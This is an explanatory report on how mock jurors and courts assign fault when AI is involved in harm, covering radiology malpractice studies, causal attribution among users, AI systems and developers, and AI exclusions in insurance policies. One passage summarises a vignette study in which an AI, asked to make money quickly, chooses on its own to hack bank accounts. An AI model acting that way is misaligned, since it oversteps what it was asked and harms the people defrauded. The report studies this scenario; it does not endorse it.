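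In a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI, the psychologist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues gave 1,334 American adults one of two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Xi and Shroff (2025) explain in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* that participants answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met their duty of care, where "no" meant siding with the patient.

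The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of each case. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, using figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
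| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, it neither helped nor hurt the radiologist significantly. When it caught the problem, it hurt the radiologist in both cases. Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the defence, more so in the brain case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

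Both error rates are easy to misread, however. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI catches ten of them and raises ten false alarms. Only about 1% of its all-clears are wrong (10 of 980), but it misses half the bleeds. Although half of its flags are wrong, a flag raises the chance of a bleed from 2% to 50%, which is a strong reason to look again. Yet in the brain case, participants who knew the 50% figure judged a radiologist who dismissed the flag no more harshly than others judged one who had received no warning. In the cancer case, they judged the radiologist who dismissed the flag more harshly.

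### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team reused the brain case for a follow-up in Nature Health in March 2026. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug that made the bleed worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again with the flag, and missed the bleeding both times.

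The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single reading, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that 52.9% is close to the level without any AI. That comparison uses figures from two studies, because the follow-up had no group without AI.

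The experiment did not test why the second reading mattered. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird says that if wrongly disagreeing with the AI will count against radiologists in court, they have a reason to go along with its false alarms, which leads to unnecessary tests for patients.

### The same treatment with and without the AI's support

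Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the test with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts use lay juries.

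In the story, a hospital's AI recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment always harms the patient, and participants learn this. They then rate, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. A doctor who rejects one dose gives the other, so the results also show how people judge the same treatment with and without the AI's support.

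| Group | Dose the patient received | AI recommended it | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US public | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German public | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The AI's support raised the rating in all six comparisons, and four of the differences were statistically significant. The differences were small, at most three quarters of a point. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily hinder medical AI. The results suggest that an operator who follows a wrong output has some protection, provided that no rule required a further check.

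### A user, an AI and its developer

In other experiments, participants judge cause directly. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies, one with 50 participants and the others with about 160 each. In the basic story, a man asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the AI at 80 out of 100 as a cause of the loss and the user at 42.

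The order reversed when the user had told the AI to hack the bank. The user scored 82 and the AI 62, although the AI still carried out the theft. Letting the AI choose the goal, and not only the means, made no significant difference. People seemed to care mainly about who had chosen the harmful act.

They also held humans to a stricter standard for the same act. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, a person who hacked accounts on an AI's instructions scored 84, compared with 62 for an AI that followed a person's. One reason may be that people think a human could have refused.

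The fourth study added a developer. In scenarios where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had known from testing that the AI could help attack banks and had released it anyway. In scenarios where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not tested its safety adequately and the user had left it unsupervised. Participants also estimated, again from 0 to 100, how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution.

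| Party | User chose hacking: causal rating | User chose hacking: likelihood without party | AI chose hacking: causal rating | AI chose hacking: likelihood without party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 85.7 | 58.8 | 38.1 | 57.4 |
| AI | 54.3 | 23.8 | 73.3 | 18.7 |
| Developer | 77.9 | 28.7 | 81.8 | 27.5 |

The causal ratings do not follow the but-for test. In the first story, participants gave the user the highest causal rating, yet thought the loss would probably have happened without him. Perhaps they assumed that someone else would have misused such a dangerous system. They thought the loss much less likely without the AI, but gave the AI the lowest causal rating.

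A lawyer might still defend the user's high rating. Hart and Honoré, whose work the NESS test builds on, observed that people tend to treat free and deliberate human acts as the real causes of events. That idea concerns legal cause, the second stage of the law's inquiry. The participants may have been answering the questions from both stages at once, and a court can avoid this by asking the jury each question separately.

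As with Shapley shares, a party's rating depended on which other parties were listed. When the AI chose to hack, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 38 after a careless developer was added to the story, even though the user now also left the AI unsupervised. The user's rating dropped to 25 in the fifth study, where Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. Nobody had told participants that the ratings must add up to 100. A lawyer could therefore shift blame away from a client just by describing the rest of the system in more detail.

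### Drivers and automated cars

In earlier research on cars, as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated system less. Franklin and colleagues found in 2021 that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. These results are compatible, because dividing blame within one car is a different task from comparing two kinds of driver. Dividing blame within one car is closer to a mixed decision pipeline. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), a paper on workplace teams, similarly reports that people shifted responsibility for a shared error onto the human, even when they were that human themselves.

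In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (2024), Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied what influences how people assign responsibility. They showed 50 people 16 simulated commutes in which a human and an AI could share the driving but failed to arrive on time. The human knew about closed roads and the AI knew about traffic jams. Partway through, the human decided who would drive the rest of the way.

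The commutes came in pairs that differed only in whether the opposite decision would have meant arriving on time. Participants held the human about 6 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when it would have, although the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. They also held the human more responsible for a decision that was unwise given what the human knew. A model predicted the human's average ratings well (a correlation of 0.83) by combining how much one would have expected the opposite decision with whether that decision would have worked.

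A much simpler measure, time spent driving, worked better for the AI and predicted its ratings almost perfectly (0.96). Participants also differed a great deal. For 21 of the 50, time spent driving was the best predictor of how they judged even the human, so a group average can hide several different ideas of responsibility.

### Blaming a machine that cannot pay

Jurors cannot assign a percentage of fault to an AI model, but some would if allowed. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Their views on whether the AI systems they used had minds of their own made little difference.

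The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Part of that is arithmetic, since the remaining shares must still add up to 100%. After allowing for this, the deployer's share was lower than expected in 26 of 95 answers. One participant had put 10% on the victim, 40% on the deployer, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI, then changed this to 25% on the victim, 30% on the deployer and 45% on the user. The victim would therefore have lost a quarter of the damages instead of a tenth.

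Participants ranked the parties' fault more reliably than they assigned exact shares. When they believed one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when they described two parties in the same terms, they gave them shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. Likewise, the fact that a real jury's 33% is below half probably means more than the exact figure.

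### Bias or a sound judgement about care?

The two radiologists in the follow-up study missed the same bleed after the same flag, and their patients suffered the same harm. Neither patient would have received the drug if their radiologist had reported the bleed, so the but-for test gives the same result for both radiologists. Yet the share of mock jurors who found the radiologist careless differed by 22 percentage points between the two cases.

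This is consistent, because care and cause are separate questions. It is harder to say whether the double reader really took more care. A first reading without the AI produces an independent opinion, which protects against automation bias. It also shows that the radiologist did not just dismiss the AI's flag. A radiologist can follow a good procedure every time, even though nobody can promise to see every bleed.

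On the other hand, the double reader had two chances to find the bleed and missed it twice, the second time with a warning. Someone who has already decided that a scan is clear may also be slower to admit a mistake. Protection against automation bias helps most when the AI is wrong, but here the AI was right.

The mock jurors' leniency is still defensible if reading scans twice prevents errors across many patients. A standard of care has to guide doctors before anyone knows which cases will go wrong, so it makes sense to credit a good procedure even when it fails. But if hospitals found that reading twice caught no more bleeds, the same leniency would be a bias, rewarding hospitals for a routine that protects only their doctors. A vignette study can't show whether the second reading helps patients. The leniency towards the radiologist who ignored a flag with a 50% chance of being right is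 harder to justify, because a flag with those odds is still well worth acting on.

The same distinction applies to payments. Suppose two operators each release $900,000 to the fraudster without calling the supplier. One compared the invoice with earlier ones before looking at the model's output, and the other read only the model's clearance. The first took more care, and a court could reflect this when it sets percentages of fault. But a call would have stopped either payment, so the first operator's failure to call is no less a cause of the loss. The extra check also does not excuse breaking the call-back rule. It is uncertain whether jurors would give the first operator much credit for it, because according to AJMC nobody has tested double reading where the AI missed the problem too.

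### What vignettes leave out

A vignette takes a few minutes to read, whereas real jurors hear experts disagree, watch the defendant testify and may see the scan itself. Seeing the scan could make them harsher. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to forgive a trained specialist for missing it. Most malpractice cases settle, so there are few verdicts to check the experiments against.

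The participants also answered alone, without deliberating. If twelve jurors were each as likely to side with the patient as the people in the follow-up study, a majority would favour the patient before any discussion in about 94% of juries after a single reading and 47% after a double reading. If early majorities usually prevailed, deliberation would widen the gap between single and double readings from 22 percentage points to about 47. Deliberation could also narrow it, for instance if a juror reminded the others that the radiologist in the double reading had looked at the bleed twice.

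## What causal link do insurance clauses on AI require?

A jury can divide a loss by percentages, but an insurance policy usually either covers a claim or does not. The result may depend on a phrase such as "caused by" or "arising out of", which determines how closely AI must be connected with a loss before the insurer can refuse to pay.

The insuring clause grants cover, and the exclusions remove some of it. Each has its own phrase linking the loss to its cause. The policyholder normally has to prove that a loss falls within the insuring clause, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies.

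The insuring clause alone can determine whether a policy covers a payment fraud. Many American crime policies cover losses that result "directly" from the use of a computer. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against the oil company Apache, whose staff had received a false request by telephone and email to change a supplier's bank details. They checked the request by calling a number on the fraudster's letter. The court considered the email incidental to a payment the staff had authorised. Two years later another appeals court ruled for American Tooling Center, which had sent about $834,000 to someone posing as its Chinese supplier. It held that computer fraud had directly caused the loss, although employees had taken several steps between the emails and the transfers. Chubb advises buyers of crime insurance to check whether an AI-generated output counts as an "instruction".

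### Four connecting phrases

The table ranks four phrases from the closest link to the loosest, as they would work in an exclusion for AI.

| Phrase | What the insurer must show |
|---|---|
| "Solely caused by" | AI caused the loss and nothing else contributed |
| "Caused by" | AI was a proximate cause, meaning an effective cause and not just part of the background |
| "Arising out of" | The loss had some causal connection with AI |
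| "In any way involving" | AI played some part in the events, perhaps without changing the result |

An exclusion for losses "solely caused by" AI would rarely apply, because few losses have a single cause. Similar wording is more common in the insuring clauses of accident policies, where it favours the insurer. In *Jason v Batten*, an English case of 1969, a man had a coronary thrombosis after a car accident. His policy covered injury caused by an accident independently of all other causes, and his claim failed because his arteries were already diseased.

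English courts usually read "caused by" as a reference to proximate cause. In *Brian Leighton (Garages) v Allianz* (2023), a sharp object pierced a fuel pipe under a petrol station, and the leak forced the business to close. The policy excluded damage "caused by pollution or contamination". The Court of Appeal held that the exclusion did not apply because the proximate cause was the damage to the pipe, not the pollution that followed. New York's highest court took a similar view of "caused, in whole or in part, by" in *Burlington v NYC Transit Authority* (2017). A contractor's excavating machine touched a live cable that the transit authority should have identified and switched off. The accident would not have happened without the machine, but the contractor had done nothing wrong, and the court held that the phrase required more than a but-for cause.

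"Arising out of" covers more remote consequences. In *Dunthorne v Bentley* (1996), a driver who had run out of petrol crossed the road to get help, and a car hit her. The English Court of Appeal held that the other driver's injuries arose out of the use of her parked car. Crawford (2026) explains in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that American courts generally require only a causal connection. His example is an email program that suggests a reply containing a crucial mistake. Normally the person who failed to proofread it would be at fault and the policy would cover that human error, but it might not if it had a broad AI exclusion.

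A clause that uses the phrase "in any way involving" may not require AI to have caused anything. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that it is easy to imagine claims in which generative AI was "involved" somewhere in the chain of events.

### When English law finds two causes

A proximate cause does not have to be the latest one. During the First World War, a German submarine torpedoed a ship, which reached the harbour at Le Havre but sank there days later after repeatedly striking the bottom as the tide fell. The owners were insured against the dangers of the sea but not against acts of war. In *Leyland Shipping v Norwich Union* (1918), the House of Lords held that the torpedo was the proximate cause because it was the most effective one, so the insurer did not have to pay.

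Sometimes two causes are about equally effective. The leading English case, *Wayne Tank v Employers Liability* (1973), closely resembles a mixed decision pipeline. Wayne Tank installed equipment to carry hot wax in a plasticine factory, using plastic pipe that could not withstand the heat. One of its employees switched on the heating and left it unattended overnight, before anyone had tested the equipment. The factory burned down. Wayne Tank's liability policy excluded damage caused by the condition of goods it had supplied.

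Two of the three judges thought the unsuitable equipment was the dominant cause. The court also concluded that the exclusion would defeat the claim even if the equipment and the employee's carelessness were equally important causes. The policy excluded damage caused by defective goods, and the goods would still have been a cause of the damage.

If the other cause is uninsured but not excluded, the policyholder can recover. *FCA v Arch* (2021) extended this rule in a dispute over business losses during the pandemic. Some policies covered losses from a disease that occurred within 25 miles of the premises. Insurers argued that the government would have closed businesses anyway because of cases elsewhere. The UK Supreme Court rejected this use of the but-for test. It held that every case of the disease was an equally effective cause of the national restrictions, so the local cases were enough.

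*Arch* did not overturn the rule for excluded causes. In *University of Exeter v Allianz* (2023), disposal experts had deliberately detonated an unexploded bomb dropped 79 years earlier, in 1942, and the explosion damaged student housing. The Court of Appeal held that a war exclusion defeated the university's claim because dropping the bomb was at least as effective a cause of the damage as the decision to detonate it.

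### The American approaches

American states disagree about what happens when a covered cause and an excluded cause combine. Courts in many states look for the efficient proximate cause, the one that predominated or set the others in motion. In *Xia v ProBuilders* (2017), a builder failed to connect a water heater's exhaust pipe, and carbon monoxide poisoned the homeowner. The builder's liability policy excluded pollution. Washington's Supreme Court held that the insurer should have defended the builder, because the careless installation was a covered cause that led to the pollution. By the same reasoning, the payments processor could argue that the false entry in its record was an ordinary clerical error that led the model to clear the payment.

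California's Supreme Court found cover for a different reason in *State Farm v Partridge* (1973). A man had filed down the trigger mechanism of his pistol to make it fire more easily. He drove over rough ground while hunting rabbits, and the gun went off and injured a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries "arising out of" the use of a vehicle, but the court held that the policy covered this injury because altering the gun was an independent cause.

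The processor could compare the skipped call to the altered trigger, because its rule required a call whether or not the processor used a model. The insurer could answer that the operator skipped the call because the model had cleared the payment, so the skipped call was not independent of the model. The operator's history of calls would help show whether that was the reason.

Florida allows a policyholder to recover under a property policy when a covered cause and an excluded cause combine and neither is the main cause. Texas requires the policyholder to separate the covered part of a loss from the excluded part, which would be impossible if the loss were $900,000 sent in one transfer.

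Insurers have written clauses to avoid these rules. An anti-concurrent causation clause excludes a loss that an excluded cause contributed to, even if another cause also contributed, at the same time or in any order. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, insurers used such clauses to refuse claims for houses that both wind and flooding had damaged. Courts in many states enforce them, but California and Washington do not let insurers use them to avoid the efficient proximate cause rule.

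### The 2026 ISO forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers start from. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints in full. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the separate part of a policy that covers products and finished work.

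All three AI exclusions use the phrase "arising out of", and none mentions other causes. The same set of new forms contained an assault exclusion that expressly includes negligence in training, supervising and monitoring the attacker. A policyholder could therefore argue that ISO would have mentioned careless supervision of AI if it had wanted to exclude it.

That argument may not succeed, because a court can reach the same result without a list. In *Mount Vernon v Creative Housing* (1996), the victim of an assault in a New York building sued the owner for poor security. The owner's policy excluded claims "based on" assault, which the court read as equivalent to "arising out of". The exclusion applied because the victim would have had no claim without the assault, even though the owner was accused of carelessness. An insurer could similarly argue that a claim for failing to check an AI's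 output would not exist without the output.

The ISO forms would not affect the payment case, because the client lost money and suffered no injury or property damage. The fraud screen may also fall outside ISO's definition, which requires a system trained on data and able to "create content or responses". A clearance is arguably a response, but the form's title and examples, such as text and images, suggest something more like a chatbot. In *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (Gale, 2025), Joseph Lam of Verisk said that businesses had used AI for decades and that customers saw unique risks in generative AI.

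### The absolute exclusions

W. R. Berkley's exclusion is much broader. It is meant for errors and omissions, directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies, the last of which cover people who manage benefit plans. The text, reproduced in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI "by any person or entity". Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The fraud screen clearly meets this definition, and Gale notes that even a statistical model might.

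Hamilton Insurance Group has used a looser connecting phrase but applied it only to generative AI. According to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, its wording excludes claims "in any way involving" such AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data in response to user prompts. A model that only screens payments would probably fall outside this definition. Haynes Boone describes a clause that uses the same phrase but applies only to the insured's own use of generative AI.

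In April 2026 the lawyer Jonathan Hopkins presented a specimen absolute exclusion to the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market. The specimen, in *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), uses almost exactly Berkley's words. The presentation is not evidence that London insurers have adopted the clause.

The specimen applies to AI use by anyone, so a business could lose cover without using AI itself. One item excludes claims over the insured's failure to detect content that a third party created with AI. Suppose the processor had no model and the fraudster used a chatbot to write a convincing request. The exclusion would apply to a claim that the operator should have spotted the fake, even though the processor's only mistakes were human.

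The specimen also lists human failings in the use of AI, such as inadequate procedures and training or a breach of any duty concerning its use. So the processor would struggle to argue that poor supervision of the model was a separate, covered cause, as Wayne Tank unsuccessfully argued about its employee's carelessness.

### The payment claim under four phrases

Suppose the client claims $900,000 from the processor, whose technology errors and omissions policy covers negligent services. The policy excludes loss connected with "the use of AI", and the definition includes the fraud screen. The table shows the likely result for each connecting phrase, in the original case and two variations.

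| Phrase in the exclusion | The model wrongly clears the payment and the operator skips the call | The operator pays before reading the wrong clearance | The model flags the payment and the operator ignores the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely caused by" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| "Caused by" | Excluded in England if the clearance was a proximate cause; varies by US state | Covered | Covered |
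| "Arising out of" | Probably excluded | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| "In any way involving" | Excluded | Probably excluded | Probably excluded |

In the original case, AI was not the sole cause, because the false entry and the skipped call also contributed. Under "caused by", an English court would have to decide whether the clearance was an effective cause despite the operator's lapse. If the clearance and the lapse were both effective causes, *Wayne Tank* favours the insurer.

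In the last column, the model worked properly and made the loss less likely, so it would be odd to say that the loss arose out of its use. But the model was still involved, so under the loosest phrase the processor could lose its cover for an operator's mistake that the AI had helped guard against.

In the original case, the result under "arising out of" depends on how strictly a court applies the phrase. If the insurer had to prove that the client would have kept its money had the processor not used AI, it might fail, because the probability of that is the 44% to 69% calculated earlier for the no-model baseline. An exclusion for loss arising out of "an error in an AI output" would be easier for the insurer to prove, because the baseline would then be a correct flag, which raises the probability to 94%. If a court required only some causal connection, the operator's reliance on the clearance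 would probably be enough.

Once a broad exclusion applies, the insurer would pay nothing, whether a court attributed 10% of the loss to the model or 90%. If the exclusion covers only losses "solely caused by" the model, even a small contribution from the operator would preserve cover for the whole claim. The division between model and operator would still matter when the processor tried to recover money from the developer.

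How the client presents its claim can also affect cover. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* notes that cover often depends on the legal nature of a claim rather than the technology involved. If the client sued only over the skipped call, the processor might find it easier to keep its insurance, and so to pay. But the insurer could still investigate the events, and a clause that applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI does not depend on the client mentioning it.

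### Which policies contain these wordings?

Fenwick describes the cyber insurance market as fairly stable. Many insurers treat AI as a new way to commit familiar offences, such as breaking into systems or deceiving staff, and some have confirmed that they cover deepfake fraud. But even without an AI exclusion, a cyber policy may not cover a bad output. Ropes & Gray note that an operational error is not a cyber incident in the usual sense, so technology errors and omissions insurance is a better fit. Chubb warns that buyers should also check how a cyber policy defines a "security failure" when AI is only a contributing cause. That definition could matter in the payment case, where nobody broke into the processor's systems.

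Technology errors and omissions policies vary more. Fenwick reports that some insurers refuse to cover AI outputs or exclude AI-related errors, while others add endorsements that expressly cover certain AI risks. Berkley's absolute exclusion is available for errors and omissions policies. Ropes & Gray reports that AIG has also sought regulators' approval for forms with broad AI exclusions.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the policies that contain such clauses. The best figures concern filings, which American insurers make with state regulators before using many kinds of policy form. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The records include errors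 and omissions insurance, but most attention has gone to general liability insurance and umbrella policies, which provide extra cover above it.

These figures could overstate or understate how widely the forms are used. An insurer that files one form in 30 states may create 30 records without adding the form to a single policy. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents, calls filed forms a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters may use only for riskier customers. But the count leaves out non-admitted insurers, which do not have to file their forms and which sell much of the specialist cyber and technology cover. Phillips (2026) reports in *Viewpoint* that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but that not all have put the exclusions into use.

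The Big “I” article reports that regulators rejected fewer than 1% of the filings in early 2026, although they had approved only about 41%. They rejected AI exclusions for reasons including overly broad language and poor definitions. Gale found one exclusion, filed by Frederick Mutual, that defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence".

### Reasons and objections

Insurers' main worry is that AI can repeat one mistake many times. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system on a production line, which could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on. Lam argues in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some customers at all.

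Insurers have good reason to limit cover for losses that hit many clients at once, because the same mistake can be repeated across them. If the fraud screen's developer had sold it to 200 processors, one flaw could produce claims against all of them in a week. But that is no reason to refuse a single claim in which an employee ignored a rule. Harrington (2026), in *AI Exclusions*, reports that Chubb excludes AI incidents that cause "widespread" losses simultaneously but covers some others. This exclusion addresses the problem more precisely.

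Policyholders object that broad exclusions could remove most of the cover they pay for. Harrington argues that if Berkley's clause said "a computer or computers" instead of "artificial intelligence", the policy would be almost useless to a modern business. Phillips complains that insurers could refuse a claim because an AI tool was present, even when human error was the main cause. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) recommends that buyers negotiate to remove phrases such as "arising out of" and to keep cover for negligence and incidental uses of AI.

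If negotiation fails, policyholders can still rely on rules of interpretation. American courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve real ambiguities against the insurer. According to Policyholder Pulse, they also tend to reject readings that let an exclusion "swallow" the cover. This last argument is strongest for a company whose main service depends on AI, such as the payments processor, and weaker if the policy would still cover a reasonable range of other claims.

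An American insurer whose policy includes a duty to defend also generally has to defend an entire lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. The insurer might therefore pay the processor's legal costs while the two argued about the exclusion. Policyholder Pulse adds that a new exclusion may suggest that earlier policies covered AI. That helps most with general liability policies, where coverage often depends on when the injury happened. Under technology errors and omissions policies, coverage usually depends on when the client makes the claim, so a policy from 2023 would seldom help a processor that a client sued in 2026.

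Courts have not yet settled any of these arguments for AI. In July 2026 the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that there was no leading case on how to interpret an AI exclusion, and none appears to have followed by early December. She expects the first disputes to concern errors and omissions or directors' and officers' insurance. Berkley wrote its absolute exclusion for these policies, so the first ruling may well concern a clause that lists human failings alongside those of AI.

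## How can a policy deal with unchecked outputs and mixed losses?

Insurers and policyholders can agree in advance how a policy treats an AI model's output, how that output must be checked and how to divide a loss, rather than covering or excluding everything the model does. Insurers already sell policies that treat an output as the policyholder's own work, but clauses that divide a loss between a model and its operator are much harder to find.

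### Treating the output as the insured's own act

Errors and omissions policies usually cover a "wrongful act" by the insured, such as negligence. An insurer could argue that a model's output is not a person's act. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, summarising a report on this market by the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), explain that an underwriter may agree to cover a person's failure to detect a language model's error but not a fault in the insured's own software. On that view, the payment processor's cover for the $900,000 loss would depend on whether the loss was attributed to the operator or the model.

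A policy can define in advance whether an AI tool's output counts as the policyholder's act. Weaver and Sterba (2025), in *AI is Changing Cyber Risk*, advise that when an AI tool gives a customer bad advice, the policy needs to treat the output as "your act". Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) states that businesses with its cyber policy do not have to argue that a language model's failure was a wrongful act, because the contract already establishes this. Since August 2025, the insurance company Embroker has added an endorsement to eligible quotes for technology errors and omissions insurance. The endorsement confirms that services provided through AI are covered, and pays up to $150,000 to fix or remove a flawed system at a client's request, even before a formal claim. These are the sellers' descriptions, so a buyer still needs to read the clauses.

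With such a definition, the client's claim would fall within the insuring clause no matter who made the error. But an AI exclusion elsewhere in the policy could remove the cover, unless the policy gave the definition priority over it. The definition should apply only to the grant of cover. Otherwise, a chatbot's false statement might count as the insured's breach of a policy condition.

Other endorsements cover specific AI events. Coalition (2024) extended its definition of a security failure to include an "AI security event", in which AI causes a computer system's security to fail. It also extended its funds transfer fraud cover to deepfakes. Neither extension clearly fits the payment case, where nobody broke into a system and the fraudster needed no deepfake.

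A policy that names an event also leaves open whether the insured took enough care. Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* lists negligence claims over AI products that got worse over time as covered for eligible technology businesses. Chubb expects disputes over whether a business monitored such a decline reasonably.

Another approach is to insure the model's performance. GARP (2025), an association of risk professionals, describes cover for under-performing AI from the start-up Armilla, a partner of Lloyd's. If cover depended only on an agreed standard of accuracy, the insurer would not need to establish what the operator did. But such a policy would not pay for a client's loss from a missed fraud if the fraud screen still caught 97% of frauds, as promised.

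### What counts as a review?

An insurer may cover a model's outputs only if a person reviews them. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, reports that underwriters increasingly refuse claims under clauses that exclude "unvetted machine-learning decisions", but names no policy or dispute. Armilla's *Evolving Generative AI Usage Policies Create New Uncertainties for Insurers* describes a similar rule in the terms of use of the AI supplier Anthropic, which required "a qualified professional in that field" to review the content or decision in high-risk uses before anyone finalised or distributed it. The rule specifies who must review and when, but not how thoroughly.

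An English case about a cargo of fuel, *MOK v Argo*, suggests how a court might interpret a vague requirement. The policy required "inspection/certification" of the cleanliness of the pipelines used for loading. A surveyor opened the drain valves and tapped the pipes to hear whether they were hollow, and the surveying company asked the terminal about earlier cargoes. The High Court judge, Dias (2024), thought this was enough, although sampling would have been more thorough. The clause prescribed no method, so it required only the steps usual in the industry for finding out whether any residue would harm the cargo.

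However, nobody certified the pipelines until March 2023, years after the loss. Dias held that the missing certificate breached the policy by itself, even though the inspection was satisfactory. She had already rejected the claim on other grounds, so her remarks on the certificate do not bind later courts.

On this reasoning, a clause that requires only "human review" would not demand the best possible check, and a quick approval might satisfy it if that were standard practice across the industry. But the surveyor still had to do something that could reveal a problem. An operator who reads "cleared" and clicks "release" has learned nothing about whether the new bank account is genuine, so an insurer could reasonably argue that no review took place.

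A good condition therefore states what the reviewer must check besides the output. For the payment processor, this could be a call to the supplier on a number the processor held before the request arrived.

A review condition should also deal with isolated lapses. In *Lonham Group Limited v Scotbeef Limited & Anor*, Fraser (2025) quotes a policy that required a cold-storage company to "take all reasonable and practicable steps" to include its declared trading terms in its customers' contracts. The policy listed examples of such steps and preserved cover if the company took them but still failed to include the terms. A review condition written this way would protect a processor whose software normally blocked payments without a recorded call, but not one that had a rule requiring calls and never enforced it.

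The Lloyd's Market Association notes that businesses cannot get the full benefit of AI if people must constantly oversee its output. A policy can reasonably require a call for every change of bank details, but not for every routine payment to a known account.

### When checking would not have prevented the loss

Whether a missed review defeats a claim depends first on the type of policy term that required the review. Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* explains that an English insurer can refuse the claim if the policyholder breached a condition precedent, but can only seek damages, which are usually small, if the policyholder breached an ordinary condition. A term's label helps to show its type but is not always decisive.

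In *Lonham*, the meat company Scotbeef claimed £395,588 from a cold-storage company over mouldy meat. The storage company had told its insurer that its trading terms limited its liability to £250 per tonne, or about £26,000 for the 102 tonnes destroyed in 2020. But it had not made those terms part of its contract with Scotbeef. After the storage company went into liquidation, Scotbeef pursued the insurer. Covington's *Insurance Recovery UK EMEA Case Law Snapshot 2025* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal found the insurer not liable because the storage company had breached a warranty and a condition precedent.

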